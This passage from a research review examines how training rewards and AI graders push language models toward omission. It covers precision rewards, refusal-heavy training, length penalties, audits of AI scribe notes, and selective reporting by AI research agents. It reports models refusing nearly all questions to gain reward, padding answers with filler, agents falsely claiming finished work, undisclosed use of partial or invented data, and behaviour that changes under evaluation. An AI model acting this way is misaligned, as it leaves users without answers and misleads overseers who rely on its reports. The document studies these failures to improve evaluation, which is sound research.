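This is the most direct evidence that training can teach omission. When the reward measured only support, the Llama model lost more than half of its coverage. The rest of the set-up stayed the same, so the reward must be the cause. Some of this loss may still reflect caution, since the averages include questions that the models had to answer from memory.

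Rewarding the number of supported sentences didn't solve the problem. Qwen's answers grew from 16.0 to 19.9 claims, but their coverage of what the questions required fell from 0.459 to 0.418.

The researchers describe a stable trade-off between support and coverage, but its size depended heavily on the model. Adding the checklist to the support reward barely lowered the Llama model's support (49.9%, against 51.2% without it) and left its coverage well above the starting level. For Qwen, the same change erased most of the gain in support. All of these results rely on AI graders, and Gemini 3 Flash helped both to write the checklists and to grade the answers.

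The habit of saying less also spread to other tasks. After training for support alone, Qwen's win rate in creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%, although a story has few facts to get wrong. This result fits the suggestion in the theory section that a model might learn a general habit instead of weighing each claim.

### More facts, but easier ones

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the researchers at Meta who proposed smoothed precision as a reward, warn that training for precision shortens answers. Their own results are more complicated. Their full reward is −1 for an answer in the wrong format, and otherwise

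S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W

where S and T are the supported and total claims, as before, and W is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 if it doesn't. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
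|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, partly because smoothed precision favours answers with more claims when precision is equal. The expected loss of detail appeared earlier, before reinforcement learning, when the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

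With GPT-4o as the judge, those less detailed answers won 51.0% of comparisons with the originals. They also contained a smaller share of errors, so the judge may not have detected the missing facts, or it may have given the lower error rate enough weight to offset them.

The reinforcement learning made answers less relevant but did not reduce the number of facts. With precision as the only reward, the win rate fell to 43.5%. Adding the bonus for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell further, to 36.9%. The researchers found that the model was adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

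This is the substitution of easy facts for difficult ones that the theory section predicted, and neither claim counts nor precision can detect it.

The relevance term brought the win rate back up to 54.4%, with slightly fewer supported claims than with precision alone. The term is only a partial remedy, because the judge compares whole answers and doesn't identify missing content. The win rate is also based only on an AI's judgments, as no people checked the answers.

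#### Repeating the experiments

Amatya and colleagues tested this method and four others on the same Llama model. None did significantly better overall than the untrained model. One of the two isolated exceptions came from FAITH, a method whose biographies had shrunk to about three words.

FAITH's biographies averaged 0.6 claims, against 27.6 for the untrained model. They had the highest precision of any method (0.374) but by far the lowest F1 (0.036), which shows how misleading precision can be on its own. The collapse happened before reinforcement learning, when fine-tuning on short answers to quiz questions cut the average length from 274 words to 3. Reinforcement learning left the length there, so the result isn't evidence that a grader taught the model to omit.

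With Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, 36% of the biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. In an early run without the relevance term, the model responded to a request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez with a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for precision. The disclaimer alone would have scored 0 because it contained no claims, so a model that has no information about its subject can earn a high reward by adding filler.

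The 36% figure doesn't show that the reward caused the filler, because every method that wrote long biographies had irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of them. Removing irrelevant claims lowered this method's precision on biographies by 4 points and the untrained model's by 7. On more general requests, this method lost 15 points and the untrained model lost 13. The run also had only about a tenth of the original training, so it is a weak test of the published results.

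*KnowRL*, another of the five methods, provides clearer evidence of learned caution. Its reward includes +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If p is the chance of being right, the expected reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so refusing is better whenever p is below two thirds. In four of the five training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. In the fifth, which used the published settings and a preliminary round of fine-tuning, it refused about 0.2%.

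The original developers' finished model also became very cautious. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the calculation leaves out refused questions.

#### Other ways to earn credit for support

A model can also avoid errors by copying sentences from its source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as a form of reward hacking and adds a check for trivially true statements. The check compares each sentence with the question alone to find any that need nothing from the source. If a user asks about a migraine trial, "The trial studied patients with migraine" would earn no credit. The check would remove the emptiest filler, but a model could still include true but unimportant details from the source.

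### Rewarding recall as well

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward for recall from facts the original model could already state. They sampled eight of its answers to each question, split them into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They then removed duplicates and minor claims from the supported ones and used the rest as a checklist. Training rewarded the model for covering the checklist and for getting those facts right. A separate reward model scored the truthfulness of each claim.

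The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B on LongWiki, a set of questions built from Wikipedia articles, and LongFact, the open factual questions that Wang and colleagues also used. Recall here is the number of supported claims relative to a fixed target.

| Reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.614 |
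| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.793 | 0.633 |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.672 | 0.729 |
| Both | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.776 |

Training for truthfulness alone nearly halved recall on LongWiki, and adding the checklist reward restored it. With both rewards, precision and recall rose above their starting values on each test. This is good evidence that developers can reduce errors without training a model to say less.

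The effect on LongWiki didn't appear on LongFact, where recall rose slightly even when the reward covered only truthfulness. Precision rewards therefore don't always reduce the number of correct facts, and the difference may depend on how much the model knows about the questions.

The checklist has the same weakness as other model-written lists. It contains only facts that the original model mentioned in at least one of its eight answers, so training won't encourage the model to add a fact that it always leaves out.

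Rewarding recall alone causes the opposite problem. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model learned to use chemistry software with a reward that counted how many of the necessary calls it made and did not penalize extra ones. The model averaged 18.3 calls per question when about 3.2 were needed, and in 97% of cases it used up its allowance before answering. Adding precision to the reward cut the average to about 3.1 calls. The checklist-only reward in *From Refuse to Richness* similarly more than doubled the number of claims in Qwen's long answers and halved the share of answers that were fully supported.

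### Penalising length

Developers often correct a reward model's preference for long answers by subtracting points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this can move the problem to another feature of the text. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B against a strong open reward model and used

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four training runs for each value.

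As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right, as the chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. These changes did not occur with λ = 0, so the penalty caused them.

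A length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and reward models already tend to score them lower. The penalty could therefore lead a model to leave out the caveats a reader needs. The experiment doesn't show this directly, since the researchers measured confidence and accuracy, not missing caveats. It does rule out learned caution as the reason for these shorter answers, because a cautious model would not become more confident as it became less accurate.

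#### Why fixed tests can miss the change

The researchers also prove that no score computed from a fixed set of texts can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every text. The proof uses an artificial case in which the reward is length plus confidence plus quality, each with a standard deviation of 1. A developer removes length from the reward. The average effects on the trained model are then

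change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

The correlations are those in the model's own writing before training. Suppose β = 1. If longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and quality, the correction lowers quality by 0.5, whereas with a correlation of −0.5 it raises quality by 0.5. The test scores are the same in both cases because the reward model and the test texts are the same.

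Suppose a model's longer summaries of the drug trial are usually the ones that report the dropout. Removing the reward for length would then make the dropout figures rarer, even if the reward model passed every test on summaries by other writers. Developers can detect this only by examining what the trained model writes. The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough of this evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

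### Persuading evaluators who lack the source

A model could also learn to make a poor answer more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen and colleagues reported that training with feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at writing computer programs or answering questions about long stories.

Other researchers later found that the code cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. When the other researchers supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward.

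They didn't repeat the programming task or the tests with human evaluators, so they haven't refuted the whole study. But the story experiment is poor evidence about what ordinary training does, and it didn't measure omission. It mainly shows what can happen when neither the writer nor the grader has the information to tell a good answer from a bad one.

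## Graders and reviewers of real long-form work

Most of the evidence so far comes from planted gaps, short answers or small models. The documents people rely on are often longer, and nobody has marked where their faults are. The best-studied of these documents are clinical notes written by *AI scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the clinician to sign. Auditors can compare the note with what people said.

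### Omissions in clinical notes

In three audits, human reviewers classed between 54% and 86% of the errors as omissions. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) reported the 54% figure in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*. They turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, which a researcher and a medical resident read aloud to two commercial AI scribes. The residents then found 127 errors across 31 of the 44 draft notes. They counted an omission when a note left out "key information", such as which ear an examination finding concerned.

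The other two audits used checklists. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, staged 14 visits with trained actors as patients and listed what each note should report. ChatGPT-4 then wrote three notes from each transcript. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, reused the visits and checklists to test five scribes. The researchers judged 13 errors capable of causing severe harm or death, and nine of those involved omissions. Two scribes, for example, left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

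The three audits are less independent than they look, because two share their test cases and some researchers worked on more than one. A checklist also makes omissions easier to find than inventions, because each missing item leaves a box unchecked, while a rater has to spot an invented detail unaided.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied 31 physicians who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes from real visits. The physicians checked 356 of their own notes, usually on the same day. They reported omissions in 18% of those notes, invented content in 11.5%, and misattributed or wrongly included content in 9.3%. An omission was anything the physician would have included when writing the note without AI. Omissions were more common than inventions but were less often rated a serious risk to the patient if left uncorrected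 (7 of 64 omissions, compared with 9 of 41 inventions).

### Why a stricter count finds fewer

Omissions make up a much smaller share in the largest recent count. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also ran the deletion tests on clinical notes, put 142 recorded or staged consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of fault and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 important enough to review. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements.

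That left 618 findings across 177 notes (31.3% of all notes). The share of notes with at least one finding falls to 24.8% if we exclude invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got right. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

The table compares the five studies. The share for Taylor and colleagues is the 64 omissions divided by all 142 errors their physicians reported.

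| Study | Notes | How reviewers found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42 | Checklist | 86.3% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 14 visits on each of five scribes | Checklist | 76.3% |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 | Residents read the notes after acting out the visits | 83% and 54%, by product |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | Physicians checked their own notes | 45% |
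| Fox and colleagues | 565 | AI search, then AI refutation | 23.1% |

Different products and patients could explain some of this, and so could the teams' different ways of counting. To measure the effect of their own standard, Fox and colleagues compared verdicts on 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, under four sets of rules. The lenient instruction was to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record.

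| Reviewer | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with an upheld error | Omissions among upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to refute | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, told to refute | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with a tiebreak | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to be lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

One change of instruction raised the share of the same notes judged faulty from about a quarter to nearly all. Neither figure is the true error rate. The two clinicians also saw 13 possible errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and they judged all 13 genuine, which suggests that the strict count misses many errors.

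The standard of review explains much less about the share of omissions, which stayed between 22% and 34%. Even if a reviewer had accepted every proposed error in the sample, only 31% would have been omissions. The remaining gap to 54% or 86% must have another cause, such as the search for errors or the scribes themselves. A person with a checklist looks for every required fact, whereas one in twelve passes in this search was specifically for missing facts.

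When the panel tried to refute the reported errors, it also upheld only 6.1% of those from the omission search, compared with 24.6% of those from the search for invented content. A reviewer can easily confirm a wrong dose from the transcript, but can nearly always argue that a missing fact didn't need to be in the note. Another model pass examined 40 rejected omissions. It attributed 26 of the rejections to the fact being unimportant or not required in that kind of note, and 10 to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. It considered only three of the rejections to be mistakes, and a physician who reviewed those three agreed with the panel.

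Two of the studies have similar results when we count notes with omissions instead of individual errors. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, and the physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study reported omissions in 18%. The methods were so different that the similarity could be a coincidence, but the results suggest that omissions are common in scribes' notes even by conservative counts.

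None of these audits shows that a learned evaluator caused the omissions. The studies don't report what rewards the developers used in training, and some omissions have a more likely explanation. In 53 of the census findings, for instance, the note left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud. All 53 came from one product and appeared in both of its note templates, which suggests that the product's formatting caused them.

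### Evidence from outside note-taking

*Dont ignore omissions!*, by Reiter, describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues of the medical advice models gave in 100 real cases. Models gave potentially seriously harmful recommendations in 23% of the cases, and 76% of those were omissions. Reiter knows of no comparable finding outside medicine that omissions are the bigger problem, though researchers have reported omissions in translation, weather forecasts and computer code.

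In a controlled legal test, *TriBench-Ko* (2026) gave 13 models Korean legal material and statements about it, such as a summary of a court decision, and asked whether each statement was true or false. Some of the false statements were correct texts with a legally necessary part removed. Failing to detect these omissions was a dominant weakness, particularly in tasks that required models to retain and combine legal information. However, a model might reasonably label an incomplete summary "true" if everything in it is correct, so the format may exaggerate the problem.

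### A grader whose warnings went nowhere

Companies also use AI graders to monitor customer-facing agents. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI grader scored the agent's conversations, and a separate pass-or-fail gate determined which ones counted as failures. The paper compares the gate's results with a thorough human review of the transcripts.

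In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, and the automatic gate caught two of them. In a second batch of 100 conversations, one analyst confirmed 23 defects, and the gate flagged none. Both samples are small, and the second had only one reviewer, but the gate clearly missed most of what people found.

The grader itself detected far more. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with confirming an order or with the contents of the cart. But it could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, used the brand's voice and personalised the reply, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. None of the notes affected the gate, which failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

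The "one in five" therefore describes the gate and is poor evidence that AI graders can't detect defects. It fits better with the results on incomplete checklists. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people confirmed were in areas the rubric had no category for, such as safety and keeping track of the order.

The study also doesn't report how many of the missed defects were missing steps and how many were wrong ones. It sorts defects by how much of the conversation a reviewer needs to see. The system did moderately well on faults visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic, but caught almost none that depended on the whole session. Both groups could include either kind of error, such as an agent failing to place a confirmed order (a missing step) or adding an item nobody asked for (a wrong one).

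Skipped steps may well be more common among the defects that can only be spotted with context, though without a count this is a guess. In one conversation, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should check the cart for dairy first, but a reviewer who saw only its last message couldn't tell whether it had.

### Grading documents of ten thousand words

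Most tests of AI graders use answers of a few hundred words or fewer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which measures how often a grader agrees with expert judgments of longer texts. Its 1,966 texts average about 9,250 tokens and include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews.

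Across eight graders, each with up to four kinds of instruction, average accuracy was 56%. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference text, reached 67%. The scoring counted a tie as wrong whenever the experts had a preference, so the 56% average can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Ties could also help explain why GPT-5.2 scored as low as 15% on one set of surveys. The graders don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

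The researchers divided each of the six datasets into quarters by length and tested four of the stronger graders without references or rubrics. Accuracy generally declined with length on only three datasets: one set of research reports, the surveys and the chains of reasoning. On a second set of research reports, it peaked in the second-shortest quarter. The medical reviews showed no clear pattern, and some graders did better on longer creative writing. Each quarter contained different documents, so the longer texts may also have been harder or easier to grade for reasons other than length.

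One example does look like a case where the grader missed an omission. A chemist asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on general methods, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The higher score seems to reflect the amount of related material rather than whether the question was answered. But the researchers chose this case to illustrate a problem, and the benchmark as a whole doesn't separate missing content from errors, poor organisation or differences in taste.

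Rubrics and references helped graders on some tasks but not others. On the second set of research reports, a rubric raised average accuracy from 55% to 71%. On the medical reviews and the content of the surveys, graders did worse with a rubric. This fits the earlier finding that a list helps only if it contains the right items.

#### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are a harder case, because even experts disagree about what a good one needs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark kept only judgments they reported being strongly confident in. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced human.

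With so few pairs, the 60% has a margin of about ten percentage points either way, so it is only weak evidence of any skill. TASTE also doesn't isolate omission, since a researcher might reject a proposal for lacking a control experiment or for having a dull idea. The result still matters for checklists, because a model that can't tell which proposal experts prefer may also judge poorly what a proposal must contain.

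### Why length hides gaps

Gaps are probably harder to find in long documents, though the benchmarks don't test this directly. A long document usually has more required facts, so the writer has more chances to drop one. If a writer has an independent 2% chance of dropping each required fact, a text that needs 10 facts is complete 82% of the time, and one that needs 100 is complete only 13% of the time. In the audit by Kernberg and colleagues, notes were less accurate when the transcript was longer and when the checklist had more items. With 14 visits, both correlations were borderline (p = 0.05).

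Confirming that a fact is missing also takes more reading than confirming that it is there. A reviewer looking for the dropout rate can stop at the first mention, but has to read to the end of the document to be sure there isn't one. Some annotation schemes count misplaced facts, like those in the deletion tests, as omissions and others don't, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same report.

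#### A reviewer who checks ten claims

Reviewers seldom check everything in a long document. Suppose a report on the migraine trial makes 100 claims, five of them false, and leaves out five facts that it should contain, including the dropout in each group. A reviewer picks 10 of the stated claims at random and checks each one perfectly. The chance that all five false claims escape the sample is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

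The reviewer therefore has a 42% chance of finding at least one false claim, but no chance of finding a missing fact, even by checking all 100 claims, because missing facts aren't among them.

How this affects the writer's incentive depends on the penalty for a caught error. In the theory section's terms, d_c is 0.1 and d_o is 0. With the illustrative penalty of 4 points, the writer does best to state everything, even wild guesses, because the reviewer rarely checks. Omitting claims improves the writer's expected score only when the reviewer checks more than 20% of them. If the reviewer checks them all, the writer does best to omit any claim less than 80% likely to be true.

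A harsher penalty has the same effect as more checking. Reviewers who find one false claim may well distrust the whole report. If the writer then loses 19 points instead of 4, even when reviewers check only 10% of claims, the writer scores better on average by dropping any claim that is more likely false than true. So a light spot check mostly encourages bluffing, and checking more claims or penalizing errors more heavily shifts the incentive towards omission unless someone also looks for gaps.

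The remedy is for the reviewer to also sample facts from the trial's records and look for each in the report. If the records contain 100 required facts and the report omits five of them, ten such checks have a 42% chance of finding at least one omission. If the reviewer instead checks five of the report's claims and five facts from the records, there is a 23% chance of finding at least one false claim and the same chance of finding at least one omission. This only works if the reviewer has the source, which readers of an agent's report on its own work often lack.

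### Omissions that nobody found

Records of real use include only the omissions that somebody noticed. Biro and colleagues point out that a clinician can recognise a wrong statement on the page but has to remember a missing one, which gets harder after seeing several more patients. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, a detail that the scribe left out and the physician also forgot would not have been counted as an omission. Similarly, the census total excludes any error that none of the twelve searches proposed. But memory may not be the only factor, because physicians checking draft replies to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors.

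Two independent reviewers can give some idea of what both missed. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15, the other in 9, and 8 of these were the same. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations:

estimated total = 15 × 9 / 8 ≈ 17

The two people together flagged 16 conversations, so this estimate suggests they missed about one. But the method assumes that every flag is correct and that a defect one reviewer misses is no harder than usual for the other to find. Omissions probably violate the second assumption. If neither reviewer knows that a trial report should mention dropout, both will miss the omission, and their close agreement will make the estimate too low.

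Another approach corrects the rate that a grader reports, using its known mistakes:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a grader catches 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flags 2.7% of complete ones, as the enumerate-then-check method did in the deletion tests. If it flags 10% of a clinic's notes, the corrected estimate is (0.100 − 0.027)/(0.246 − 0.027), so about a third of the notes have an omission. Zhang and colleagues note that this correction doesn't work for a gate like theirs, which flags nothing. A clinic would also need to measure both rates on a set of its own notes whose omissions it already knows, because the grader's cut-off did not carry over from the test notes to commercial ones.

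## Selective reporting and sandbagging by AI systems

An AI agent that does research decides which results to report, so it can leave out whole experiments as well as inconvenient sentences. *Selective reporting* means presenting favourable results and leaving out unfavourable ones, and every sentence in the report can still be true.

Suppose an agent analyses a trial of a drug that does nothing. It compares the drug with placebo in 20 separate groups of patients and calls a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The probability of at least one significant result is

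1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If the agent can use only results that favour the drug, the probability of at least one false positive among 20 groups is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. With 100 groups it is 92%, and an agent can run 100 comparisons in minutes.

The agent then reports that the drug changed the number of headache days in patients over 50 (p = 0.03). This result and the description of the test are both correct, and the report omits only that the agent ran 20 tests. A reader who knew this could require a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which would bring the overall chance of a false finding back to about 5%.

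A significant result is weaker evidence of a real effect if the agent ran many tests and reported only the best one. If a single planned test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a result significant at the 5% level is 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as likely when the effect is real as when it isn't. If the agent instead picks the best of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of getting a significant result even when there is no effect, so the ratio can't exceed 1/0.64, or about 1.6. A grader that checks only the report's claims would find nothing wrong with a report that omits the other 19 tests.

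### Controlled tests of AI research systems

Some AI systems already choose, run and write up experiments by themselves. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The task was to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, which the researchers invented so that it couldn't have appeared in the systems' training data.

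Both systems use an internal scoring function to choose which experiment to take forward. The researchers collected sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on three kinds of data: training, validation (for choosing between methods) and test (for one final check). They then reversed only the test scores. A function that ignored the test data, as it should, would make the same choices after the reversal. The table shows how often each system chose the experiments at either end of the ranking, over 200 trials per condition.

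| System | Rank on training and validation data | Chosen, original scores | Chosen, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The reversal is artificial, and a human researcher might also distrust an experiment with good validation scores and a terrible test score. But the winner's test score is still the best of several, like the finding about patients over 50, so presenting it as if it came from a fresh test isn't justified.

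The systems also left out facts about their data. In another experiment, the researchers mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method tested on all of them shouldn't score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs and one other, it used only part of the data or made up its own, and some of its papers didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and didn't disclose it in either paper. The reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping, which sounds more like a shortcut than a plan to deceive.

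A test of whether the systems cherry-picked measures also found little sign of intent. The systems had two equally valid measures of accuracy, and the researchers altered the data so that one looked worse. Agent Laboratory mostly chose according to the order in which the instructions listed the measures. When one particular measure was listed first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure looked worse.

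### Reports on real research tasks

Newer studies have examined agents' reports on more realistic problems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) classifies the failures of eight agents on 100 research tasks. It counts 498 cases of omitted limitations and 125 of invented results. If every agent attempted every task, about 62% of the reports omitted limitations. Overclaiming was even more common, with 625 cases. The two categories must overlap, since a writer who overclaims has usually left out a limitation that would weaken the claim.

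False statements are more prominent in *Into the Unknown* (2026), which graded 135 papers written by nine agents. The grading was severe, and no paper passed. In 85 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 falsely claimed that work had been completed. But 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as training logs or a plan written before the evaluation. A reviewer would need those records to discover which experiments an agent had run and dropped.

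Agents also often don't report their failures. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a study that ran ten models in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Of 849 failed runs, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. Such a message is a false claim as well as an omission, so a grader with access to the outcome could catch it.

Agents don't always report selectively when they have the opportunity. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies. The researchers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. This surprised the researchers, and 7 of 11 survey respondents had also expected the agents to cherry-pick or to keep testing until something looked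 significant. Two case studies are too few to establish how often agents report selectively.

### What developers measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports how often a classifier flagged training episodes for a final report that contradicted what the model had done. On tasks shared with earlier models, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison. Over each model's full mix of training tasks, which is a looser comparison, the rate fell from about 0.45% for Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The classifier would probably miss a report that leaves out a failed test, because the omission doesn't contradict anything the model did.

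The second measurement covers omissions directly. It used about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which one AI probed the tested model and another judged its behaviour. The judge gave separate scores for leaving out facts the user would clearly find important, for not disclosing bad or lazy work, and for falsely claiming to have finished. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models. Anthropic describes its two omission scores as broadly similar to those of other recent models.

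We would expect that difference if developers can detect and train away false claims more easily than omissions, though a single comparison is weak evidence for that explanation. The judge was also a language model, Claude Mythos 5. If it overlooks gaps as the graders of clinical notes did, the omission scores are too favourable for every model.

Models may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses readings of the models' internal activity during these simulated sessions. In 43% of sessions for the newer Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, the readings linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. Cheema criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, which leaves it unclear how far to trust a low omission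 score.

### Giving the reviewer the logs

A reviewer who sees the full record of the experiments is more likely to notice when the paper omits some. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured the benefit with an AI grader based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of four faults, they assembled 100 projects with the fault and 100 without it. The grader saw either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

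| Fault | Paper alone: caught | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: caught | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best test result | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |

The grader was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For selective reporting, the gain came almost entirely from catching more cases, since false alarms hardly changed.

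The grader would still be hard to use in practice. If one project in ten reported only its best test result, the share of flags that were correct would be

(0.1 × 0.67) / (0.1 × 0.67 + 0.9 × 0.27) ≈ 22%

Without the logs, it would be about 12%, barely above the 10% a reviewer would get by flagging projects at random. The researchers also had to plant many of the faults in the last two rows, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

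Anthropic applied the same method to its own reporting in the system card, on a small scale. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The model judged the draft accurate but had reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". For instance, the draft described one incident in detail but covered two related observations only in aggregate, and its list of the audit's blind spots omitted some that staff had identified. Anthropic replied that it needed outside approval to describe the two observations and considered them less worrying than the incident it described in detail.

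A current model given the source can find real omissions in a long document. But nobody knows how many it missed, and the request specifically told it to look for omissions.

### Asking the model to confess

When no reliable log exists, the developer can ask the model what it left out. In *confession training*, the model writes its answer, then a separate account of any shortcuts, failures or violated instructions. The reward for that account depends only on its honesty, so admitting to 19 unreported tests doesn't lower the answer's score.

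This removes one reason for the model to stay silent, but the grader still needs the logs to reward what the model admits and penalise what it leaves out. Without them, the grader can't distinguish a full confession from a partial one, so the model could learn to admit only something minor.

Models can also confess to things that aren't true. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detection, Llama-3.3-70B confessed to each of four traits that nobody had trained it to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of these confessions may be accurate, since ordinary training can unintentionally produce a model that invents citations.

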